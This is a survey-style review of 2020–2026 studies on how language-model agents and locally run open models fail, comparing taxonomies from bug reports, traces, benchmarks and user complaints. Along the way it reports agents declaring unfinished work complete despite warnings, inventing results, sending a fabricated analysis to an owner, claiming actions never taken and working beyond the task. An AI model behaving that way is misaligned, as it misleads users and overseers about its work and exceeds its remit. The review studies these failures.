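Studies of machine learning software show that the mix of faults can change quickly. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova et al., 2020) classified faults using GitHub and Stack Overflow records and interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. Its five main classes were the model, its inputs, its training, GPU use, and API use. These classes reflect a period when developers commonly designed and trained their own networks. Developers who start from a finished language model have far fewer opportunities to make mistakes in its design.

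Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied the failures people encounter when they run or adapt open language models on their own machines. They started with 5,302 reports from the official GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen model families, and kept 705 confirmed failures after a keyword search and two rounds of manual review. Two researchers independently labelled the symptom and cause of each failure, and their agreement was very high (Cohen's kappa above 0.92).

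| Cause | Failures | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Environment and infrastructure | 320 | 45.4% |
| User configuration and usage | 181 | 25.7% |
| Defects in the software implementation | 101 | 14.3% |
| Data and input | 83 | 11.8% |
| Unknown | 20 | 2.8% |

The top two classes account for 71% of the failures, which looks like strong concentration. On the same researchers' finer list of 27 causes, the largest, incompatible software libraries, accounts for 151 failures, or 21%. These 151 involve many different combinations of libraries, though a ready-made package of compatible versions might still prevent a lot of them. Meta has released such packages, which Yu and colleagues treat as confirmation of their findings, but the release shows only that Meta thought the problem worth solving. Failure counts from before and after the release would show whether it prevented failures.

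Symptoms were a poor guide to causes. In 239 cases the software ran but behaved incorrectly, usually by producing garbled, repetitive or otherwise bad text. The environment or the configuration caused 139 of these cases, although a user might reasonably blame the model. Another 41 came from defects in the tokenizer and related code, which convert text into the units that a model reads.

Yu and colleagues conclude that users struggle mainly with deployment and configuration, and much less with flaws in the models. Their method makes the opposite conclusion hard to reach. None of their five main classes covers what a model learned in training; the class for implementation defects covers bugs in code, such as the code that selects the next piece of text. They also found a cause for all 239 cases of incorrect behaviour but not for 19 of the 431 crashes, which is odd because a crash usually leaves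 an error message and bad text does not. People are probably more likely to report a crash on GitHub than a wrong answer, and the search terms included "crash" and "exception". The study is good evidence about what stops people from getting an open model to work, but it can't show how often a working model is at fault.

The mix of failures also changed between versions. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, configuration faults fell from 27.1% to 11.8% of reported failures, while implementation defects rose from 4.7% to 26.5%. Total reports fell by 68%, so the share of implementation defects would have risen to about 15% even if their number had stayed the same. Nearly half of the increase in their share could therefore come from the drop in other reported failures.

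### What an agent study would have to show

A study of whether an agent's faults concentrate in a few modules would first have to define those modules. If the model counts as one module, it will probably contain a large share of the faults because it takes part in nearly every step, just as a module with most of a program's code would probably contain most of its faults. Researchers would need to divide the agent into smaller parts, such as individual tools, memory functions and sections of the instructions, and then compare each part's share of the faults with how often the agent uses it and how thoroughly developers have tested it.

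To measure how far agent failures concentrate in a few defects, researchers would have to recognise the same fault across runs and estimate how often it causes failures in ordinary use. A benchmark that attempts each task once can't provide those rates. An agent may also succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another, so each task would need many runs. An agent developer would need data comparable to the service records Adams had from real customers.

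Showing that failures concentrate by cause requires the most evidence. Independent labellers would have to trace failures in different parts of the agent to the same cause, using definitions narrow enough that some failures clearly don't fit. Researchers would then have to change only that cause, rerun the failed tasks along with new ones, and find that failures with different symptoms became less common. The result should also hold across models and developers, since a cause that Lutz found in two spacecraft projects may be rare at a company that connects another company's model to an expense system. Because the common failures may be the harmless ones, the study would also have to report both the number and severity of the failures prevented.

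## What recorded runs of agents show

Researchers can often read a failed agent run from start to finish in its trace, a more complete record than engineers usually have when they investigate ordinary software. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025), the best-known study of such traces, introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which lists 14 failure modes, or recurring ways in which runs go wrong. Other researchers have since applied MAST to newer models, which gives some idea of whether agents still fail in the same ways.

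### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

A multi-agent system divides a task among several agents, such as a "programmer" and a "tester" that send each other messages. Six experts read 150 traces from such systems without starting from a fixed list of failures. They named the problems they saw, compared new problems with earlier ones, and gradually settled on a set of failure modes. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory. It is useful when nobody has a good list yet, but the result depends on what the readers notice and how finely they divide the problems into modes.

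*Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, an earlier workshop version, drew on four annotators and five systems and had 18 failure modes in four categories. The final version has 14 modes in three categories. As with ODC's defect types, the number of classes is largely the researchers' choice, so the lower count doesn't show that agents began failing in fewer ways.

Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the list the same way. Over three rounds they labelled traces separately, discussed their disagreements and improved the definitions. On 15 traces they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is higher than either pair of code inspectors achieved in El Emam and Wieczorek's study. But the annotators had already spent time settling their differences, so people who only read the definitions would probably agree less. Fifteen traces also contain few or no examples of the rarer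 modes, so the kappa is weak evidence of agreement on those.

Because reading many more traces by hand would have taken too long, a language model labelled most of the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its kappa against the experts' labels was 0.77 when its instructions included worked examples and 0.58 when they didn't, so the written definitions alone were not enough.

The model also agreed with the experts in 94% of cases, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because labelling a trace means answering 14 yes-or-no questions and most of the answers are "no". If a trace contains three failure modes, a labeller who answers "no" to everything will still get 11 of the 14 right, or 79%.

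### The 14 failure modes

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent repeats steps it has already completed | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses track of earlier messages | 2.8% |
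| | Unaware of termination conditions | An agent doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A conversation starts over for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when it should ask | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't share something another agent needs | 0.85% |
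| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent does something other than what it reasoned it should do | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | A run ends before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check accepts a wrong result | 9.1% |

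These percentages are shares of all labels, and one run can have several labels, so the 15.7% for step repetition doesn't mean that 15.7% of runs repeated steps.

Most of the modes describe behaviour visible in the trace, although the category names sound like causes. For example, step repetition counts as a system design issue, but a model might also repeat itself because of something it learned in training.

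Cemri and colleagues report somewhat different category shares for different sets of traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes one of their splits, 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which is based on more than 200 traces. The order of the categories is the same and no share differs by more than five percentage points, so the overall split is fairly stable.

Failures differ widely between individual systems. In Cemri and colleagues' data, agents on AppWorld, which work with simulated everyday apps, were prone to stopping too early. HyperAgent, a system for software engineering, mainly repeated steps and accepted wrong results. The overall shares therefore depend on how many traces come from each system. Suppose step repetition accounts for 30% of one system's failures and 5% of another's. In a collection with nine traces from the first system for every one from the second, its overall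 share will be 27.5%. If the proportions are reversed, its share will be 7.5%.

Some failure modes can't occur in some designs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep private information, unlike the systems behind MAST, whose agents share a workspace. It finds no counterpart for loss of conversation history, conversation reset or step repetition, which is MAST's most common mode. It also adds modes that MAST lacks, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the ability it needs.

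### Failure modes in runs that succeed

Cemri and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older models, all long out of date. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 runs with newer models. Their agent diagnosed outages in Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. They measured success mainly by recall, the share of an outage's true causes that the agent named.

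They also labelled the successful runs and found step repetition in more than 90% of Kimi-K2's. An engineer diagnosing an outage has good reason to query the same metric several times, for instance to see whether a service is recovering. Gemini-3-Flash repeated itself less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, so it may sometimes have failed because it checked too little. A developer who added a rule against step repetition because it was MAST's most common failure mode could make this agent worse.

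Incorrect verification was much more closely associated with failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports how often it occurred for the same three models. The gap for Gemini is 52 percentage points, the same as Sebin and colleagues report, so the two studies probably analysed the same runs.

| | Gemini-3-Flash | Kimi-K2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean recall | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
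| Failure modes per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Incorrect verification in failed runs | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| Incorrect verification in successful runs | 14% | 43% | 50% |
| Runs with loss of conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure across the models. Confusingly, they also list it among the flaws from which a run can recover, though the table gives some support for both descriptions. With GPT-OSS-120B, half of the successful runs also contained an incorrect verification.

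The connection may also be partly circular. An agent that confidently submits a wrong diagnosis has, almost by definition, failed to check it properly. A labeller who knows the diagnosis was wrong will naturally record an incorrect verification, whatever caused the mistake. Sebin and colleagues don't say whether their labeller knew the outcome. A better test would be to show the labeller only the part of each run before the final answer, without the result, and see whether the label still predicts failure.

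Counting the modes in each run can exaggerate the number of causes. GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs had twice as many modes as Gemini's, but Sebin and colleagues describe its failures as cascades. A small mismatch between reasoning and action leads the agent away from its instructions, and it ends up working on something else. Under MAST, such a run has several modes, though preventing the first mistake might have prevented them all. Kimi-K2 shows a similar pattern in about a quarter of its failed runs. A tool returns a minor error, and the agent stops working on the outage and starts debugging its own scripts.

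### Whether the leading failures changed as models improved

The comparison between Gemini and the two weaker models is the cleanest evidence because the tasks, agent software and list of failure modes were the same. Memory loss disappeared in Gemini, the strongest model. Reasoning–action mismatch affected 31% of Gemini's runs, compared with 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's and 92% of Kimi-K2's failures. Incorrect verification fell less, from 94% of failed runs to 66%. It is Gemini's leading problem mainly because other problems declined more.

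This comparison covers only three models of different strengths, all in use at about the same time, but the result fits what one would expect. A better model is less likely to lose track of its task or contradict its own plan. It can still make mistakes it doesn't detect, and the tasks it fails will tend to be those where mistakes are hard to detect.

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) also examines Gemini-3-Flash, but with different software around it. Gemini-3-Flash did the work, and a stronger, more expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, occasionally gave advice. The paper compares several ways of deciding when to ask for advice, including ARIA, a policy that learns the timing from earlier runs. A language model assigned each failed run a primary MAST mode. The table covers 150 runs per setup on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs in real open-source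 programs.

| When the worker gets advice | Success rate | Failures mainly due to verification | Failures mainly due to ignored input |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never | 18.0% | 86% | no advisor |
| At random points | 28.0% | 68% | 16% |
| At points set by fixed rules | 41.3% | 46% | 47% |
| At points chosen by ARIA | 48.0% | 34% | 58% |

Without advice, the worker failed 123 times, and about 106 of these failures were mainly due to verification. With ARIA, it failed 78 times, and only 26 of these failures were mainly due to verification. Most of the others were labeled "ignored other agent's input". This label's share was 1.9% in Cemri and colleagues' data and 17.3% across all of Sowietzki and colleagues' experiments. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, since one comes from all labels and the other probably from primary labels only, but the difference is large enough that this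 hardly matters.

The leading failure mode changed, but the root cause may have stayed the same. Sowietzki and colleagues read a sample of traces from runs in which the advisor's last message warned that the work was off track. In every one, the worker received the warning, changed nothing and declared the task complete. Without an advisor, a run that ended this way would count as a verification failure. The same tendency to treat unfinished work as finished could therefore produce both labels, depending only on whether there had been a warning. Testing this would require a repair aimed at that tendency, such as training the worker to look for evidence against its own result, followed by reruns with and without an advisor.

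Advice prevented some failures, since their number fell by more than a third. The profile also depended on the type of task. On a customer-service test, the rate of ignored input stayed below 7%, though ARIA left only eight failures to judge.

*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark from June 2026, gives a different picture of what goes wrong. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected 1,490 tasks from professionals in 55 fields, based on projects that these people had already completed. The best agent passed 24.0% of the public tasks. Sun and colleagues then classified the failures of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Claude Opus 4.7:

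| Class | Subclass | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Approach (47%) | Wrong strategy | 30% |
| | Incomplete or abandoned work | 17% |
| Understanding (31%) | Gap in domain knowledge | 25% |
| | Invented data or results | 6% |
| Execution (22%) | Wrong output format | 10% |
| | Bug in the implementation | 8% |
| | Failure to operate a graphical program | 4% |

Sun and colleagues' scheme has no class for repeated steps, lost context or poor verification, so these problems could only appear under another name. The absence here of anything like the loops and lost conversations in MAST therefore doesn't show that agents have moved on to more sophisticated failures. In one task, an agent had to examine nine chest X-rays and decide which of two radiologists had marked each one better. It looked closely at a few images, used coordinates and rules of thumb for the rest, and submitted complete files for all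 nine. A labeller using MAST might record this as incomplete verification or a breach of the task's requirements, while one using Sun and colleagues' scheme might record a wrong strategy or incomplete work.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is domain knowledge, because Understanding and Approach together account for about three quarters of the failures. Their definitions don't support this, because they reserve Approach for cases in which the agent understood the domain but chose the wrong plan. Only the 25% in the subclass for domain knowledge directly fit their conclusion, and even this figure may be too high. The labelling test is whether a domain expert would have avoided the mistake, and an expert would also avoid many mistakes that have nothing to do with specialised knowledge.

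The most common failure labels have changed, but the studies differ in their tasks, software and lists of classes as well as in the models tested. The evidence for a real shift is strongest for memory loss and for mismatches between reasoning and action, which seem to decline as models improve. Agents have continued to miss wrong results in the studies that checked for this.

### Failure profiles of different models

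Models can also differ in how they fail without one being clearly better than another. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 example multi-agent systems with several small models from Google and OpenAI, at least 20 times each. Three of the systems used different methods to answer questions from public datasets, which allowed direct comparisons between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite mostly failed by giving vague or incomplete answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain, and GPT-4o mini tended to give complete, confident answers that were wrong.

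These models are old, but they are relevant to the question of root causes because all three may have lacked the same piece of information and differed only in what they did about it. A developer who built a check for empty answers while using one model would find it nearly useless after switching to another.

About 75% of the failures that Ma and colleagues recorded were silent, meaning that the system finished normally but returned something plausible and unusable. Only 8% were exceptions or timeouts. Crashes made up most of the GitHub reports that Yu and colleagues studied. The two studies covered different software, but the difference may partly be because users report crashes more readily than wrong answers.

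*Agents' Last Exam* and *MAESTRO* report different results on how much the model matters. In *Agents' Last Exam*, pass rates varied by 16.8 percentage points across models with the same scaffolding, but by only 4.9 to 7.2 points when the scaffolding changed and the model stayed fixed. In *MAESTRO*, the way a system organised its work had a large effect, while stronger models brought no consistent gain. A design specialised for looking up information averaged 70.6% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for a general plan-and-execute design.

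The difference probably comes from what each group compared. Sun and colleagues tested mature products that share much of their basic design, and they tested many more models than scaffolds, which by itself tends to widen the range of results across models. Ma and colleagues compared designs that work quite differently. Both results concern how often agents succeed, so they don't show what share of the failures started in the model.

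### How far human and model labellers agree

Language models assigned most of the labels in these studies, so the results depend on how accurately the models labelled the runs. To check their model's labels, Sowietzki and colleagues labelled 40 failed runs by hand and chose the same primary failure mode as the model in 35 of them (87.5%). They don't report a kappa, so it is unclear how much of this agreement is due to chance.

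Agreement was perfect for the ten runs without an advisor but only seven out of ten for the runs with ARIA, where the interesting change in failure modes occurred. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the true agreement rate with ARIA is closer to 50% or 90%. The judge also came from the same model family as the advisor, which could bias it toward blaming the worker for ignoring good advice, though the human check of the warnings reduces this concern.

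Sun and colleagues used two models to classify the failed runs and describe no human check of the classes. OpenAI's Codex summarized each run, citing evidence from the logs, but to save money they did not let Codex read the full transcript. GPT-4o then assigned a class based only on the summary, so it could not use anything the summary left out. The scheme defines trouble with graphical programs as an infrastructure failure, while the published results count it under Execution. A human reviewer would probably have caught this mismatch, though it affects just 4% of the failures.

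*MAESTRO* shows that judges can disagree even when they have the same information. Ma and colleagues gave several models the final response, the correct answer and the same list of failure types. The models often agreed on whether a run had succeeded but not on why it had failed. In one case, a system replied that its tools could not determine which country a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly came from. GPT-OSS-120B classified this as an empty prediction and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a wrong fact. Neither label fits well, because the system did give an answer and its claim about its tools might have been true.

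Judges who worked only from records made after the run also missed some failures entirely. One system got stuck in a review loop that kept producing the right answer but never submitted it. A judge who sees the right answer in the record may count this run as a success. Ma and colleagues therefore prefer to label runs using information collected while the system is working.

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, tested judges without relying on human opinion. They took successful runs and inserted faults that made them fail, such as a repeated step or an early stop, so they knew the correct diagnosis for each. The best unaided judge, GPT-5.1, was right only 18.15% of the time. Their own method, which breaks the trace into structured steps and checks for one type of failure at a time, was right between 28% and 54% of the time.

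These results are far worse than the agreement rates in the other studies, at least partly because the task is harder. Recognising that a run contains a bad check is easier than working out which event made the run fail, particularly when one mistake leads to several others. Planted faults may also look unlike natural ones. But the harder task is the relevant one for root causes, because a model that names the visible problems in a trace about as well as an expert may still be unable to find the fault behind them.

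### What benchmark runs reveal and what they leave out

Recorded runs are useful evidence because the researcher knows what the task was, usually has a correct answer to compare with, and can repeat the run. Some failures would be nearly impossible to understand without them. The traces of several of Ma and colleagues' plan-and-execute runs show that one agent found the correct answer and another kept rejecting it until time ran out. A user would have seen only a timeout and might have blamed a slow service or a weak model.

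The weaknesses of this evidence come mostly from how researchers build benchmarks. Before a task entered *Agents' Last Exam*, reviewers checked whether it gave enough context, engineers tried it, and the expert who wrote it had to fill any gaps. Real users don't prepare their requests like this. Each run started on a freshly prepared machine with the right software installed, which removed many of the outages and configuration problems that affect deployed agents. Specification faults and external faults will therefore be rarer in the benchmark than in ordinary use.

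Researchers sometimes remove more of these failures during the analysis. Sun and colleagues considered timeouts and exhausted resources to be limits of the environment, so they left them out of their breakdown. Sowietzki and colleagues couldn't label runs that crashed without leaving a usable trace, mainly on a test of command-line tasks. Both exclusions are reasonable, but they increase the share of failures that seem to come from the model.

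The recorded runs also rarely involve people. When a system in *MAESTRO* needed a human reply, another language model supplied it. A real user might notice a mistake halfway through and correct it, or might change the request and cause a new mistake. Neither is likely to happen in a benchmark built around a fixed task.

Finally, almost nothing in these runs has consequences outside the test. An agent that submits the wrong animation or misdiagnoses a staged outage gets a low score, and the next run starts from a clean machine. The scores measure the quality of the result, not harm, so an agent that fails to fix a bug could get zero whether or not it also deletes somebody's files. Counts of benchmark failures therefore can't show whether dangerous failures have different causes from harmless ones, as they did in Lutz's spacecraft data.

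## What bug reports and reports from use show

Benchmarks leave out many of the outages, vague requests and real consequences that deployed agents face. Developers and users record these when they report bugs, ask for help or complain online. The records come from agents that people were trying to build or use for real work, but they cover only failures that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting.

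### The same failure types in two sources

Li and colleagues show how much the choice of source matters. They applied the same scheme of 65 failure types to 1,196 failures from GitHub, where developers share code and discuss its bugs, and to 397 failures described in research papers.

The GitHub searches, which ended in mid-2025, returned about 7,000 results. After cleaning, 995 bug reports and proposed code changes remained, and 467 of these described at least one usable failure. A discussion often covers several failures, so a language model that had not seen the list of types split each discussion into separate faults, and people checked its work. The failures came from 229 projects, and no project supplied more than 9% of them.

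Each failure has four labels: who or what was mainly responsible, the type of failure, the stage of the work, and the ability involved. The stage is planning if an agent plans to use the wrong tool, and execution if it picks the right tool but sends malformed arguments.

| | GitHub | Research papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Failure type** | | |
| External API or tool failure | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| Tool misuse by the agent | 14.9% | 2.8% |
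| Badly formatted input | 5.4% | 0% |
| Misinterpreted perception | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Planning failure | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| **Stage** | | |
| Execution | 77.3% | 30.7% |
| Planning | 5.9% | 24.9% |
| The model and its training | 6.0% | 30.2% |

On GitHub, external tool failures outnumber planning failures by 315 to 8, while the papers suggest that planning failures are about three times as common as external tool failures.

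Inconsistent labelling is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A second person labelled 150 of the GitHub failures without seeing the original labels, and Cohen's kappa was 0.71 for responsibility, 0.69 for stage, 0.67 for ability and 0.65 for type. On 80 failures from papers, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.79. This is fairly good agreement, especially with 65 types to choose from. Kappa was only 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot round, before the researchers rewrote their rules for borderline cases.

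One of those rules may have widened the gap. Annotators assigned each failure to the stage where the fault entered if there was evidence of it, and otherwise to the stage where the failure first became visible. Bug reports often contain an error message but little about what the agent was planning, so annotators would tend to assign doubtful cases to execution, even if they agreed closely with each other.

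The gap in the execution stage stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points when Li and colleagues reweighted the projects or left out the ten largest. It was also 47 points when they compared GitHub with only the 22 papers that reported experiments on language-model agents. The wording of the search mattered more, with execution's share of the GitHub failures ranging from 51% to 89% across the four groups of search terms.

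Li and colleagues warn that these differences reflect which failures are visible in each source, and that they can't tell an unreported failure from one that never happened. Suppose deployed agents have 100 tool outages and 900 bad plans, and developers report 25% of the outages but only 1% of the bad plans. The bug tracker will then contain 25 outages and nine bad plans, so outages will make up 74% of the reports but only 10% of the failures.

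Reporting habits probably do differ this much. Developers can paste the error message from an outage into a report, but a bad plan may just lead to a mediocre result. Researchers have nearly the opposite incentives. They may rerun or exclude a task when an outage spoils the experiment, as Sun and colleagues did with timeouts, whereas they can write a paper about a planning failure.

Papers almost certainly don't reflect the true mix of failures, so part of the difference between papers and GitHub comes from what researchers choose to write about. If papers did reflect the true mix, an external tool failure would have to be about 115 times as likely as a planning failure to appear on GitHub.

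The GitHub records also seem to understate how often faults combine. Only ten of the 1,196 failures (0.8%) are labeled as joint responsibility, but Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault in about a third of the failed runs they examined. A developer who has found one fault that explains a bug has little reason to look for another.

### What developers report and fix

Two other studies of developers' records looked specifically for root causes. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied 40 popular open-source Python projects. They collected closed bug reports and accepted code changes, used GPT-4.1 to remove those that weren't about bugs, and examined a random sample of 385 from the remaining 13,602. In the sample, 234 came from frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build agents, and only 37 from finished applications.

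Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,268 posts and pieces of code for *When Agents Fail*. Of these, 951 came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the rest from GitHub and Hugging Face's forums. The researchers excluded the framework makers' own projects because they wanted to study bugs in the agents themselves.

The first column of figures in the table below comes from Shah and colleagues, and the other two come from Islam and colleagues. Each row roughly matches classes with similar definitions, and a dash means the scheme has no close equivalent.

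| Root cause | 40 popular projects, mostly frameworks | Stack Overflow posts about agents | GitHub projects that build agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data in an unexpected format | 28.0% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Incompatible or missing software versions | 21.9% | 14.1% | 13.0% |
| Inconsistent handling of the agent's state | 14.1% | – | – |
| Wrong or missing program logic | – | 23.1% | 40.9% |
| Mismatch with a model's or library's interface | 11.6% | 14.5% | 11.6% |
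| Errors lost or badly handled | 8.0% | – | – |
| Wrong, missing or ambiguous settings | 4.2% | 16.6% | 16.8% |
| Limits or changes in an outside API or library | 3.3% | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Faulty prompts | – | 6.1% | 5.6% |

Shah and colleagues list root causes that add up to 361 faults instead of 385, and they don't explain the difference. The first column's percentages are therefore shares of 361.

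Of the large causes with a clear match in both schemes, version problems are the most consistent. Libraries for building agents change very quickly. LlamaIndex, for example, released more than 140 versions in 2024. Islam and colleagues recommend software that locks a project to versions known to work together. Locking versions is one of the few single practices that might prevent many different failures, although neither study tested whether it does.

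The largest cause in the first column almost disappears in the other two. Some of this difference is probably real, since much of what a framework does is pass data between components that different people wrote. But the studies also label faults differently. For example, Shah and colleagues describe a program that handled missing values incorrectly and then stopped with an error, which they call a mismatch in data format. Islam and colleagues could reasonably call it wrong program logic, because the program's step for handling missing values was wrong.

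The shares for outside services are even harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues attribute 26.3% of their GitHub failures to external APIs and tools, compared with 3.3% in each of the other two GitHub samples. The gap may partly reflect how the studies classify failures, as one bug in the framework sample suggests. When OpenAI changed the software that programs use to contact its models, the "request_timeout" setting stopped working and an agent framework's requests began to fail. Shah and colleagues attribute this bug to an unstable model interface, which they class separately from outside APIs. Li and colleagues include changed APIs in their class for external failures. Someone using Islam and colleagues' categories might classify the bug as a version conflict or a misused API.

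The sampling adds to the difference. Shah and colleagues included only closed reports and accepted changes with evidence that someone had resolved the fault. If a service goes down for an hour and comes back, a framework's developers have nothing to change, so the outage is unlikely to appear in the sample.

Even with the same labels, the results depend on where the bugs were collected. Within the broader class of program logic, Islam and colleagues attribute 14.4% of the Stack Overflow bugs to logic that was present but wrong, compared with 34.4% of those on GitHub. They attribute similar differences in other classes to the stage of development, since people often ask on Stack Overflow when they are starting to build an agent, while fixes on GitHub usually concern an agent that already exists.

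It is also unclear how reliable the root-cause labels are. Islam and colleagues report a final kappa of 0.95 for root causes on Stack Overflow, but their two labellers had only slight agreement at first and discussed their disagreements after each batch. They labelled GitHub bug reports later, with a kappa of 0.71. Shah and colleagues give kappas for selecting and sorting projects but not for root causes.

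### What bug trackers tend to miss

Neither scheme has a root cause for tendencies the model learned in training. The closest match in Islam and colleagues' scheme is a bug type for asking a model to do something it can't, such as asking a chat model for an image, which attributes the mistake to the developer's choice of model. A framework's maintainers, like companies that rent their model, can't retrain the model, so a sample of accepted fixes will rarely include training faults.

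This may be why the failures in these studies differ so much from those in recorded runs. Repeated steps, broken roles and lost conversations make up much of MAST. Shah and colleagues group such behaviour into a single symptom, which accounts for only 6.8% of the symptoms they recorded. Li and colleagues mapped their GitHub failures to MAST and found no counterpart for 63% of them.

Developers also report crashes far more often than silent failures. In Islam and colleagues' data, crashes make up 60.6% of the effects on Stack Overflow and 47.0% on GitHub, while silent failures make up 1.6% and 5.6%. In Ma and colleagues' recorded runs, however, most failures were silent. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) looked for silent failures and identified 170 in 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-related tasks.

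Shah and colleagues also asked 145 developers whether anything was missing from their list of faults. Most (83.8%) said it covered what they had encountered. Among the others, one wrote that many failures look correct but are logically wrong, and another that agents sometimes keep calling a service after solving the task. Some said coordination caused the biggest problems in systems with several agents. These comments can't show how common such failures are, but they suggest that developers encounter problems that seldom reach a bug tracker.

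Bug reports are better at showing how closely a symptom is linked to a cause. Shah and colleagues traced 26 of 28 installation errors to incompatible or changed software versions, which is nearly true by definition, since installation mostly consists of fetching the right versions. They traced only 12 of 24 cases of strange agent behaviour to the way the software handled the agent's state, and the rest had other causes. A developer therefore has a much better idea of where to look after seeing an installation error than after seeing an agent repeat itself.

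Public records may also be getting thinner. In Islam and colleagues' data, questions about agent bugs on Stack Overflow peaked in 2023. Agents may have become easier to build, or developers may have started asking chatbots for help, which would leave no public record of their bugs.

### One assistant over eight weeks

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied a single agent in much more depth. The agent is a personal assistant that runs on one Mac, carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something went wrong but every automatic check passed.

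| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Platform quirk | 1 | Invalid text stops a monitoring script on the Mac |
| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A program looks for a file in three places, and the file is in a fourth |
| Lost or diluted error | 5 | A used-up quota reaches the owner only as "Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | A language model turns error messages into a news analysis |
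| Missed step or blind diagnostic tool | 8 | A new daily job never runs because nobody added it to the schedule |

The fabrication began with one malformed character in text the assistant had collected from the web. The character cut short a request to a language model, and the request failed. The program then saved the error message where the next step expected notes. Another language model call, meant to find patterns in those notes, produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". The assistant sent this to its owner as a routine update.

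Wu divides nearly every incident into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the problem and a concealer that hides it. In this case the malformed character was the trigger and the misdirected error message was the amplifier. Removing the character would have prevented this failure, but web text will always contain other malformed characters. A very small code change sent error messages to a separate channel, which broke the whole chain. The failure had more than one root cause, and fixing one of them was much more useful than fixing the others.

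Wu treats fabrication as a fault of the surrounding software, because the model did what it was trained to do with the text it received. This is only partly convincing. A model that receives error messages where it expects notes could point this out, so its failure to do so also fits the definition of a training fault. The explanation again points to the part the investigator could repair, since Wu could easily change the software but had no comparable way to correct the model's training.

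In another incident, the agent saved a note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, unaware that the software around it treated that file specially. The software began instructing the model to send a short acknowledgment if nothing needed attention, and another component deleted these acknowledgments before they reached the owner. For 13 hours, the owner got no reply to any message. Wu now prevents the agent from writing to such files. An instruction that the file was reserved might also have worked, which would make this partly a specification fault.

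The five classes covered the last nine incidents without any changes, though the same people designed and applied them. An incident could still fit a class without existing repairs being able to prevent it. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would not have fully caught any of them. Twelve involved a kind of problem that nobody had thought to check for. Checks added afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 from recurring.

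There is some evidence that broader repairs work better. Two days after someone fixed a missing line of code in one place, the same mistake appeared in eight others. Wu turned some lessons into automatic searches of the whole code base and recorded no recurrences of the mistakes these searches covered. This evidence is limited because it covers only a few weeks and because Wu both built the searches and recorded the recurrences.

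Wu's selection of incidents is almost the reverse of GitHub's. It leaves out obvious crashes and keeps only failures that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output eventually caught about 70% of them. Automatic tests caught almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught immediately would not have been included.

Wu and Claude classified the failures without an independent check. Claude is the AI model that helped build the assistant, and it also drafted the paper. Wu says the proportions don't apply to other systems. Even for this assistant, the list is incomplete because it can't include failures that nobody has noticed.

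### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, examined complaints from a much larger group of users. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums from January 2025 to June 2026. They used GPT-5.1 to find posts that described an agent handling a task in a way the user hadn't expected, which left 4,367. These contained 6,623 failures of 23 types, which the researchers arranged in seven groups.

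| Group | Share | Most common type |
|---|---:|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Working beyond the task (7.5%) |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should (3.6%) |
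| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Single type |
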